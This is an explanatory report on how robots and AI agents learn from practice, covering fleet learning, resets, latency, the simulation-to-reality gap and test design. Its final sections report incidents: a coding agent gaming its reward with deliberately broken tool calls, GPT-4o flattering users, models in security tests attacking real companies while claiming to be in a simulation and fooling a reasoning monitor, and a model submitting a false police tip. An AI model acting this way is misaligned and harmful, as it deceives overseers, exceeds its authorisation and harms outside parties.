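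### Pooling practice across 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tests whether many robots can improve one shared policy. Its method, Collective Experience Learning, treats failures differently from RECAP. It never trains the policy on actions from failed attempts, but uses those attempts to choose which successful actions to practise:

1. Robots attempt the task, and people label each result and reset the scene.
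2. When an attempt fails, the program takes up to three seconds of observations from just before the end.
3. It searches successful attempts by the whole fleet for stretches in which the camera images and joint positions were similar.
4. It trains the shared policy more often on the actions from those stretches, then sends the updated policy back to the robots.

If one robot fails while aligning a charger, the policy is trained more on examples of other robots aligning theirs. Each policy was tested in 120 trials on two robots that had not collected training data.

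| Task | Robots | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a phone charger | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The starting policies averaged 81.0%, about the same as six people operating the robots by remote control. Practice raised the policies' average to 97.3%. As with the Ethernet cable, the robots did better than people using the same controls, but not necessarily better than people using their hands.

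On the phone-packing task, the success rate was 86.7% with 16 robots and 98.3% with 96. Each robot practised for the same amount of time, so the larger fleet also collected about six times as much data. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether variety among the robots mattered. With only eight robots, practice made the policy worse on both phone packing and stool assembly.

The choice of examples also mattered. When the 16-robot version trained on all successful attempts equally, its success rate on phone packing fell from 79.2% to 64.2%. Copying successes can therefore make performance worse, perhaps because habits learned from a fairly small collection of them can fail on other robots. Several other changes to the method's settings also lowered the success rate below its starting level.

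### Results when other teams run the methods

Each of these results comes from a team that tested its own method, knowing how to tune it and which tasks suit it. Two of the papers also report tests of competing methods, which give some independent evidence about RECAP and RL Token.

In the fleet experiment, RECAP raised average success from 81.0% to about 86%, and RL Token to about 85%. On phone packing, RECAP scored 75.0%, slightly below the starting policy, but the difference could be due to chance. Su and colleagues found that RL Token, when given the same amount of robot time as PARTS, did not significantly improve on the starting policy on average.

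These gains are smaller than those Physical Intelligence reported, but the conditions were also less favourable. The fleet team used an older VLA, ran only one round of RECAP where the company ran two on its T-shirt and box tasks, and trained RL Token on a single robot but tested it on others. Su and colleagues had to rebuild RL Token from its paper and left out its optional human corrections. For LEGO sorting, they also applied it to the whole task, although its designers meant it for one hard step. The reruns suggest that the size of the gain depends heavily on the set-up and that a method tends to look better in the paper that introduces it, but they do not refute the original results.

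Su and colleagues gave each method the same amount of robot time, but they did not equalise human effort. For PARTS, people had identified each weak step and defined what counted as success at it, so the method had information that the others lacked.

### Adapting without retraining

All these methods change a policy's parameters. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the parameters fixed during use and gives the policy a memory of its earlier attempts, including its actions and rewards. This resembles a language-model agent that reads its own history, except that the policy is trained to use that history. The training data are sequences of attempts that improve over time, such as the record of another policy's reinforcement learning. To predict the next action in such a sequence, the policy has to learn how behaviour changes after success or failure.

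Shi and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated tasks, six of which supplied the training data. GRPO updated the policy's parameters for each task, while VLRLA used only its memory.

| Tasks | Starting policy | GRPO | VLRLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six in the training data | 48.6% | 59.2% | 66.2% |
| Six new ones | 53.3% | 60.8% | 60.6% |

Without retraining, VLRLA did about as well as GRPO on the new tasks. Tests with a simpler version confirmed that new experience mattered. When the program kept supplying the history of the first attempt, success rose once and then stayed level. When it erased the history, success fell almost to zero, so the simpler policy had come to depend on its memory for basic competence as well as improvement.

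The evidence from real robots is weaker. In a fruit-placing task, the original policy succeeded in 21 of 45 runs. VLRLA succeeded in 19 on its first attempt, when it had no history to use, and in 28 on its fourth. The rise follows the expected pattern, but the difference from the original policy could be due to chance.

Another real-robot test better isolates the effect of feedback. The robot had to put a power adapter on "the plate", but there were two plates and only one earned a reward. Nothing in the scene or the instruction showed which, so the robot could find out only from the reward for an earlier attempt. Success rose after the first attempt, once this information was available. However, the policy only had to remember one bit, which is far simpler than working out why a grasp failed.

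### People's part in the robots' experience

In most of these experiments, people helped the robots learn from experience by judging their attempts, resetting the scenes or taking over the controls.

| Method | Amount of practice | Who judged success | Corrections during practice | Who reset the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | 600 to 1,920 attempts per task in the main results | People | On most tasks | People |
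| RL Token | 400 to 1,000 attempts per task | People | Optional | People |
| PARTS | 17 minutes on LEGO, 29 on the cable | Programs, with a person checking the earbuds | None | Programs where possible, otherwise people |
| FIND | 456 attempts in one run | A vision-language model | None | People, 30 times |
| Collective Experience Learning | 9,834 attempts in the largest run | People | None at this stage | People |

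People can give the robot different kinds of information. A person who looks at a finished shirt and records that the collar is facing down is reporting an outcome, as a sensor would. When a person takes the controls to correct the robot, they show it what to do, as the expert does in DAgger, so results that depend on these corrections are partly evidence for better imitation.

In the fleet experiment, policies trained on demonstrations succeeded in 36.3% of trials on average. A round of practice in which people took over to correct mistakes raised this to 81.0%. The robots' own attempts then added 16.3 percentage points, about a quarter of the total gain. This last gain may still be the hardest to get from people, since it took the policies beyond the level of the human operators.

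### Tests of transfer

Most of the measured gains are on tasks the robots practised. The fleet experiment tested its policies on new robots, but these robots were the same model and did the same five tasks. FIND's tests used the workspace where the robot had trained. Shi and colleagues went further by asking a robot to put a pepper in a pot when its training data contained neither object. VLRLA did better than the original policy, but this test had only 25 runs.

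Practice may not carry over even to a slightly different starting position. To save time, Su and colleagues often began an earbud attempt with the case already open in the gripper, so the robot saw nearly the same scene each time. During the full task, the robot opened the case itself and held it at varying angles, and some of the corrections it had learned no longer worked. Retraining on successes from the whole practice period and a sample of failures improved the results. Xu and colleagues also found that the robot succeeded less often when it performed the earlier steps itself than when a person had set up the hard step.

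## Engineering reports: why feedback loops are hard to build

In the experiments described so far, someone had already set up a working feedback loop, in which the system sensed results, a person or program judged them, and the scene was reset. Engineers' reports describe how much work these loops take to build and where they fail.

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, asked why reinforcement learning had succeeded in simulated games but was spreading so slowly to real systems. They listed nine obstacles: training data limited to old logs, few new trials, huge ranges of states and actions, safety limits, hidden or changing conditions, unclear goals, operators who want explanations, the need to respond in real time, and delays in sensors, actuators or rewards. These obstacles apply to software such as recommender systems as well as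 to machines. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, then built simulated tasks that reproduce the obstacles and analysed how they affect learning algorithms.

Most of the list still applies, although robot developers now usually start from a policy trained on demonstrations and so need fewer trials. The list has no separate entry for resetting the environment, which still takes up much of the time people spend training robots.

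### Detecting success

A feedback loop needs some way to check whether an attempt worked, and small errors in that check matter most when success is rare. Suppose a camera-based check recognises every success but also accepts 2% of failures. If the robot succeeds in half its attempts, about 2% of the accepted attempts are failures. If it succeeds in only 1%, about two-thirds of the accepted attempts are failures. A robot that rarely succeeds has the most to learn, but training it on the accepted attempts would mostly reinforce failure.

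In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026), coding agents wrote these checks for real robots. Researchers from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley recorded a few minutes of successes and failures and set targets for accuracy and speed. One agent's program detects within 150 milliseconds whether the strap of a zip tie has gone through the head. It uses two cameras because, from one angle, a strap lying in front of the head might look as if it had gone through. The check for inserting a pin into a hole combines the camera image with the height of the gripper and the force on it. The agents could study their programs' mistakes on labelled test images, but could not train on those images or change the scoring. Repeatedly tuning a check against the same images can still make it look more accurate than it is.

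Digital checks can fail in a similar way. A web page may display "order received" even if the warehouse system later rejects the order. An agent that reads only the page records a success, so a better check is to look up the order in the warehouse system.

### Resetting after an attempt

Once a robot has put a pin in its hole, it can't practise inserting it again until something takes the pin out. A coding agent can usually restart from a saved copy of the repository, but it can't take back an email that a customer has already read.

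In ENPIRE, the coding agents also wrote the reset programs, using existing tools that locate objects and plan collision-free movements. When the task is to insert a graphics card into a computer, the reset program finds the motherboard and the slot, pulls the card out while using the motor's torque to check the robot's grip, and moves it to a parking position. The programs return the robot to a point just before the hardest step, so it doesn't spend time on easy ones. The graphics card task can be reset this way because taking a card out is easier than putting it in, but no such program can restore a cut cable.

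In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much resets help a coding agent that controls simulated robots. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 391 difficult tasks through an interface like a real robot's, which provided sensor readings but normally no way to start again. They then added exact information about every object and unlimited resets, including returns to saved points.

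| What the agent could use | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sensors only | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and resets | 53% |
| All three | 68% |
| Full access to the simulator | 77% |

Resets let the agent retry a hard step from a saved point without repeating the whole task, and two-thirds of the successes with resets came in an attempt that began this way. At precise steps, such as assembly, resets helped but exact object information alone made little difference. Of 91 tasks that the agent had earlier failed at such a step, it solved 36% with resets, 21% with exact object information, and 19% in a new run with neither, so some of these tasks would have succeeded on any second try.

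### Delay

A robot that takes 50 commands a second needs a new one every 20 milliseconds. If its model needs 200 milliseconds to turn a camera image into commands, the delay in commands is

d = 200 ms / 20 ms = 10.

The robot therefore executes ten commands based on an older observation before it can use the new one. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 10 cm in that time. Such delays are realistic. *DiscreteRTC* (2026) puts the usual interval between commands at 20 to 50 milliseconds and cites a delay of 321 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, even after engineers had optimised it for speed. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that running the model on a remote server adds network delay.

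The model supplies the missing commands by outputting many at once, in an action chunk. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that chunking is standard in recent models for handling objects. In the simplest version, the robot executes 25 commands in half a second and then waits for the next chunk. If the delay is 200 milliseconds, the robot stands still 29% of the time. The pauses also change how it moves, which can put the policy in situations that its training data don't cover.

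To avoid the pauses, the model can compute the next chunk while the robot executes the current one, but the two may not fit together. Suppose the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath. Switching suddenly makes the arm jerk, and averaging the two could send it into the obstacle.

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, solve this with real-time chunking, which makes each new chunk continue the old one. Their policy creates a chunk by starting from random noise and refining it over several steps. At each step, real-time chunking pulls the result towards the old commands, more strongly for the near future than for later. With chunks of 50, a new chunk every 25 commands and a delay of ten, the new chunk has three parts:

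| Commands in the new chunk | Influence of the old chunk |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Full, because the robot executes the old commands while the model computes |
| 11 to 25 | Falls from a weight of 0.85 to almost zero |
| 26 to 50 | None, because the old chunk has ended |

The robot now moves without pauses, but it still can't react instantly. If someone moves a cup just before the camera takes an image, the robot responds 0.2 seconds later. If the cup moves just after, the robot has to wait half a second for the next image and then 0.2 seconds for the model. Starting a new chunk every ten commands would reduce the longest wait from 0.7 to 0.4 seconds but require more computing.

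Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in an Ethernet cable. They added 100 or 200 milliseconds to the normal delay. Real-time chunking made progress at the same rate regardless of the delay, while the version with pauses slowed steadily as the delay grew. With the added delay, two versions that averaged overlapping chunks made the robot shake so badly that its protective stop triggered. Even with the pauses excluded from the timing, real-time chunking finished sooner than the version with pauses, apparently because it made fewer mistakes. Each task had only ten trials per setting, so the pooled results are more reliable than those for single tasks.

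The method requires some extra computation for every chunk. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) avoids this by simulating the delay during training. This version worked as well as the original on real robots, and did better at long delays in simulation. However, developers have to estimate the length of the delays in advance.

Speed is a larger problem for models that reason before they move. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) note in *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment* that such models may generate hundreds of tokens before a single action, which is too slow for closed-loop control. To reduce this delay, one version of their model estimates the distance to objects and updates the estimate only where the scene has changed.

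General-purpose coding agents are slower still, but they can write a program that reacts faster than they do. Of 54 tasks involving movement and timing, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 when the simulation waited for it and 17 when the clock kept running. Wang and colleagues also found that, when the simulation waited, the several agents they examined usually chose each movement themselves from the latest sensor readings. When it didn't wait, the agents used a program to control the robot in 97% of the sampled attempts. The program can respond to the sensors quickly while the slower model decides whether to change it.

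Software agents can also act on old observations. An agent might read a shared file and spend a minute preparing a change while a colleague edits the same file. If the agent then saves its version, it erases the colleague's work. Servers commonly prevent this by accepting the change only if nobody has altered the file since the agent read it. Otherwise, the agent gets an error and has to read the file again.

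### Late and rare outcomes

Some results arrive too late to guide the next attempt. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give the example of a recommender system whose real reward depends on what a user does with a recommended item, which can take weeks to find out. Similarly, if a robot tightens a screw badly, the joint might hold for a month before it works loose. By then, the developers may have replaced the robot's policy, and many other things could have affected the joint.

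Late rewards slow learning and make credit assignment harder. To learn faster, developers can use an earlier signal that predicts the final result, such as whether a user opened an item or how much torque a screw took. This signal is a proxy objective, so they have to keep comparing it with the final results.

Measuring how often a rare failure happens takes many trials. A robot that drops 1% of its trays still has about a 5% chance of carrying 300 in a row without a drop. A payment agent that makes a serious error once in 10,000 payments has about the same chance of getting through 30,000 tests without one. Old logs don't solve the problem, because safety violations are usually rare in them too. Engineers can create rare situations on purpose, for example by starting the robot with a poor grip on the tray or making a test payment fail halfway, but this only covers the failures they think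 of.

### Environments that change

Feedback describes the environment at the time of the attempt, which can change afterwards. Pumps lose efficiency and pipes clog, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that a control system often has no sensor for this wear. Two robots of the same model may also respond differently to the same command. In software, users' interests shift, and a library update can break code that worked the day before.

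A policy can partly adapt if its input includes recent history, so that when the last few commands have moved the arm less than expected, the policy can apply more force. Developers can also vary friction and mass during training so that the policy copes with a range of conditions, but policies trained for the worst case in that range tend to be too cautious. Software developers can keep every library in the training environment at a fixed version. This keeps attempts comparable, but the agent practises with versions that its users may have stopped using.

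### Harmful trial actions

Learning by trial and error requires errors, and some of them do lasting damage. A robot can break its gripper, and a software agent can delete the only copy of a database. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a standard way to include such risks in training, which is to choose the policy π that achieves

the highest R(π), subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ Vₖ for every k.

R is the total reward, each Cₖ is the total cost of one kind of harm, such as collisions, and Vₖ is the highest total cost the developers will accept. A limit on the total can still allow a few collisions, and some algorithms satisfy the limits only after training. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on real hardware the damage occurs during training.

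ENPIRE relied on limits outside the policy for protection. If the arm left a permitted region, the attempt ended as a failure and the scene reset. A cap on grip force made a misaligned push stall the robot instead of breaking something, so the robots could work unattended. The agents' software had looser limits. Each agent worked in a sandbox built around one code repository but could run commands without approval and had unrestricted internet access.

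A sandbox makes most mistakes in code reversible because developers can throw the sandbox away, but this can't undo actions that reach outside it, such as sending an email. Developers can replace the real mail server with a dummy that records messages without delivering them. The agent then gets realistic responses up to the point where a person would have replied.

### Cost and the ENPIRE fleet

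Testing a robot takes many trials. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that if a robot succeeds in 90% of 70 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 80.5% to 95.9%. An engineer needs about 430 trials per policy to reliably distinguish a 90% success rate from a 95% one, which takes more than 14 hours of robot time per policy at two minutes per trial. Hardware is also expensive, and ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* reports that one company's best robot hand costs $50,000.

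Xiao and colleagues gave each of eight two-armed robots its own coding agent to test whether more robots could shorten the work. Before this stage, people had reviewed the agents' success checks and reset programs until they worked reliably. The agents then chose training methods, ran attempts, read the logs and changed the code without human help. They also copied promising ideas from each other through a shared repository.

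In Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. One agent with one robot took about five hours to reach the full score, while a team of eight took about two. On pin insertion, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The larger team was less efficient, using about 16 robot-hours on Push-T instead of five. In the pin task, robots sat idle for more of the time as the team grew, partly because the agents were summarising each other's work. The tokens needed for success also rose much faster than the time fell.

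The paper reports success rates of up to 99%, but it counts the robot as successful if it finishes the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a robot with only a 44% chance of success on each would reach 99%. Xiao and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that recovering from failure is part of the skill. This is reasonable for a robot that can try again safely, but the figure isn't comparable with a single-try success rate.

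Xiao and colleagues also compared three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code. All three solved Push-T in simulation. Codex and Claude Code reached 95% success in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. On the real robot, two of the three failed. The researchers attribute the failures to friction and movement that varied between trials and between robots, whereas the simulator gave consistent results. The comparison shows that an agent can succeed at a task in simulation and fail at it on a real robot, but one task is too little evidence to estimate how often this happens.

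### Practice in simulation or on hardware

This loss of performance is the simulation-to-reality gap. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* describes its source as a mismatch between two rules for what happens next:

simulator: xₜ₊₁ = f_sim(xₜ, uₜ, e)

reality: xₜ₊₁ = f_real(xₜ, uₜ).

Here x is the state, u is the action and e is the simulator's settings, such as the mass of an object. How much the mismatch matters depends on the task. According to Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the real robot then walked without further adjustment. A floor is easy to simulate because it stays still, but hammering a nail depends on the forces and friction between the hand and the hammer, so a robot trained in a slightly wrong simulator can learn a technique that fails in reality.

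Roboticists disagree about how far simulated practice can go. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to follow the path of language models. Developers first trained language models to imitate huge amounts of text, then made them more reliable with reinforcement learning, which now uses most of the training compute. Vedder thinks robots need the same second stage, because people can't keep correcting a robot by hand for every new task. He is highly confident that robots will do this reinforcement learning in a traditional simulator built from real situations, and that developers will then transfer the resulting policy back to real robots.

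A training method called FetchMan gives this approach some support. Techno-Science's *Dieser Roboter lernte in 150.000 virtuellen Welten* reports that FetchMan's developers trained a policy on simulated demonstrations until adding more brought little improvement, then used reinforcement learning in simulation. The training covered more than 150,000 virtual scenes. They transferred the policy to a commercial humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. Without any real-world practice, the robot walked up to an object and picked it up in 73.3% of trials in unfamiliar places. This is impressive for a direct transfer, but too unreliable for everyday use, and each trial involved only one object.

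Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at Physical Intelligence and Berkeley, puts more weight on real experience. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that once robots can do something useful, they can collect experience on the job and use it to improve. Readers' comments on Levine's essay about substitutes for real robot data outline a further argument. People have to decide which features of a simulator should match reality, and a more capable model gets better at telling simulation from reality, so what it learns in simulation may carry over less well. On this argument, substitutes can add to real data but not replace it. One reader objected that a tennis player can get quite good through drills before facing strong opponents. Another suggested that more varied and realistic simulations could keep the gap between simulation and reality small.

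Deepak Pathak, head of the robotics company Skild, calls learning on the job a "chicken-and-egg problem" in Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of to get more data*. Robots have to be useful before anyone will deploy them, but they may need a lot of data to become useful.

Both sides start with imitation and want robots to improve through practice. They disagree mainly about where most of that practice should happen, which depends partly on the time and effort involved. Real practice can be quick for a single step. Physical Intelligence's robot, for example, learned to plug in an Ethernet cable faster from 15 minutes of robot data. But if every task in every home needs such a session, the total time becomes enormous. Each attempt takes little effort in simulation, but someone has to build the scene first. NVIDIA says that reconstructing one realistic scene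 from photographs can take more than an hour.

Greater realism isn't always worth the effort either. argmin's *Reticulating Splines* says nobody knows how accurate a simulator has to be, and describes a driving study in which a simple, inaccurate model did as well as a more detailed one. A better test of the dispute would be to start from the same policy, allot equal budgets to simulated and real practice, and compare the results on real, contact-heavy tasks. None of the examples here makes that comparison.

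Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that differences in physics explain only part of the gap. Their agent's success rate fell from 77% to 28% in simulation when it lost full access to the simulator, including the exact state and resets. A policy or program developed with that access may fail on a real robot even if the simulator's physics is perfect.

### Building software environments

For code, the training environment can be almost the same as the real one, since a program follows the same rules in both. Understanding AI gives this as a reason coding agents have progressed rapidly. Developers still have to build each environment so that it starts correctly, scores correctly and doesn't reveal the answer.

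*Embodied First Exam*, which uses simulated robots, shows what building a feedback loop involves. Each task runs in containers, which are isolated packages of software, and starts from a saved scene. The simulator checks a digital fingerprint of the scene at every reset, so a changed file can't change the task unnoticed. The program that judges success runs in a separate container that the agent can't alter. The instructions state every convention that an agent couldn't work out for itself, such as units of measurement, because otherwise a capable agent could fail for lack of information.

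Wang and colleagues also removed recorded demonstrations and expert policies from tasks they had adapted from older tests, so that agents couldn't copy them. A shortcut remained in one of their own tasks, a football match between simulated humanoid robots. In the version without a graphics processor for training, agents won only with full access to the simulator, and every winner reused the opposing team's walking program.

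The program that connects a model to the environment affects the results too. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the exam's 456 main tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 22% in Anthropic's Claude Code, which reached the model through an adapter. An agent's low score can therefore reflect how its developers built the loop as well as the model's ability.

Faulty tests can penalise correct programs and reward wrong ones. Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the dates of all public holidays, without specifying an order, but the test expects chronological order. The test rejects correct programs that list the dates differently, and training makes those programs less likely. If another test checks only one year, a program with that year's dates written into it will pass, which rewards a hack. A test that sometimes fails because the computer is busy adds random noise to the reward. Developers can catch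 some of these faults before training by running a known correct solution many times, along with several deliberately wrong ones.

Even a correct test may leave out much of the job. In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, a model receives a document, such as a spreadsheet of purchase orders, and produces another, such as a list of likely errors. The best score rose from 47.6% to more than 85% in about a year. Understanding AI doubts that agents will take over office professions as quickly as these scores suggest, because most such work involves dealing with other people, who are almost impossible to simulate. An employee who finds an odd purchase order might phone the supplier, whose answer could change the task.

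Running the environments also costs money. If a developer has 1,000 coding tasks and makes eight half-hour attempts at each, one pass through the set takes 4,000 machine-hours, which the developer pays for on top of the cost of the model. Running the attempts in parallel on many machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total hours. A team working with physical robots would have to buy more robots to get the same speed.

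## Deployed systems and incidents

A developer whose product is already in use can learn from its users without having to simulate them. But users respond only to what they notice, and an agent that works on real systems can affect people who don't know it exists.

### Training on live use

The software company Cursor trains two of its models on users' responses. The simpler one, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. It runs whenever someone types or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with an example. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance of acceptance,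 the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model also learns when to show nothing. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and takes the size of the suggestion into account.

The training method requires user responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases each new version and collects reactions to it before the next update, a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

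Composer, Cursor's coding agent, handles longer tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, argues that a simulator can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer. Cursor converts billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model, and releases the new version if standard tests show no serious decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

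Cursor measured the effect with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The test had a control group, which is rare in evidence from deployed systems, but Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error. An edit can also stay in the codebase because nobody has noticed its flaws.

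Composer also learned to game its rewards. At first, Cursor discarded every training example where the agent called a tool incorrectly, so the agent learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a genuine attempt with a 30% chance of success earns −0.4 on average, while a discarded one earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples. Later, the agent began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward.

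Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking but makes it harder to get away with, because users complain if the work doesn't help them, whereas a benchmark just records a higher score. This is plausible for faults that users can see, but the company caught the problem with the clarifying questions through its own monitoring. Feedback will also become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks. Users currently respond within about an hour of an edit, but an agent that works in the background may wait several hours for a judgment of the complete result.

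### Approval and benefit

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained the following month that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

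The ratings came from real people, but they recorded how someone felt on reading an answer. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a business, and the model praises a poor plan. The user gives a thumbs-up within seconds and loses the money a year later, and nobody connects the loss to the conversation. Rating an answer before its consequences are known is close to the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton object to.

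A control group didn't prevent the mistake either, because the A/B test measured user approval, which was the wrong thing to measure. A better test would have followed up on what users did with the advice, though that is slower and raises privacy problems.

### A shop and a waste-sorting fleet

It is harder to earn a profit through flattery than to win approval that way. In June 2025, Anthropic described Project Vend, in which it and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while people did the physical work. The business started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

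The agent often had the information it needed to do better. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, it promised to keep the request in mind. An employee questioned the point of a staff discount when nearly every customer was on the staff. The agent then announced it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

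Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models had mostly stopped making weekly losses. They also had better tools, including records of what each item had cost, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The models, tools and procedures all changed, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. Many of the customers were also AI researchers who enjoyed testing the agent, which made them unusual. The Wall Street Journal tried a version in its newsroom, where reporters persuaded it to give stock away and it lost money. This test was independent, but its customers were also trying to make the agent fail.

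Evidence on robots that learn at work also comes largely from their developers. Google reported in 2023 that 23 robots had spent two years learning to sort waste in three of its office buildings. In use, they reduced the weight of items in the wrong bins by 40% to 50%. But the robots made about 540,000 practice attempts in special training rooms, compared with 32,500 at real waste stations, so the result is weak evidence of how much they learned on the job.

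### Agents told they were in a simulation

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), this prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth case, from January.

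All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve secret text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, examines how the models interpreted what they found.

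The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout the run, it wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic restarted the run from several points and changed the evidence to make a simulation less plausible. The model then mentioned possible real harm more often but acted in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence that its surroundings were real was unambiguous.

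The model could interpret that evidence. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when Anthropic showed them single results from the run without the earlier history. Anthropic calls the failure biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

Mythos 5 sometimes noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. That is a reason to expect the step to succeed, but it says nothing about the harm. Suppose that solving the exercise is worth 1, that damage to a real company costs 1,000, and that the agent sees only a 1% chance that the company is real. The expected value of the attack is

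1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.

Even an agent that is 99% sure it is in a simulation should therefore stop or ask.

The other models made different mistakes:

- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later recognised the error and stopped. When Anthropic reran parts of the attempt, however, the model usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been lucky.
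- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target and the model could reach it. The model attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised this.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its intended target, which made the task impossible. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, it tried to leave the exercise eight times but had no way to do so, then attacked a machine belonging to someone else. Only 1% of its written reasoning steps considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated party.

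In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and acknowledged relying too heavily on the models' statements about what they believed. The same problem affected one of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run to look for dangerous behaviour. In a later test, this monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. It flagged the other incidents it was tested on. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

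Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated. A simulated test therefore can't easily distinguish a model that would attack a real company from one that has recognised the test.

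These cases are a poor guide to ordinary use because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards of the public versions. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

### Forms on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic reported less serious cases in which its models had taken unintended actions on live websites. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect.

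The model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to the passage of Anthropic's report quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone. The form worked the same regardless of the model's intent, so a made-up example became a false statement to the police.

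A false homicide tip that Anthropic's Claude submitted on a Philadelphia crime website was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The police hadn't known about it until then, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

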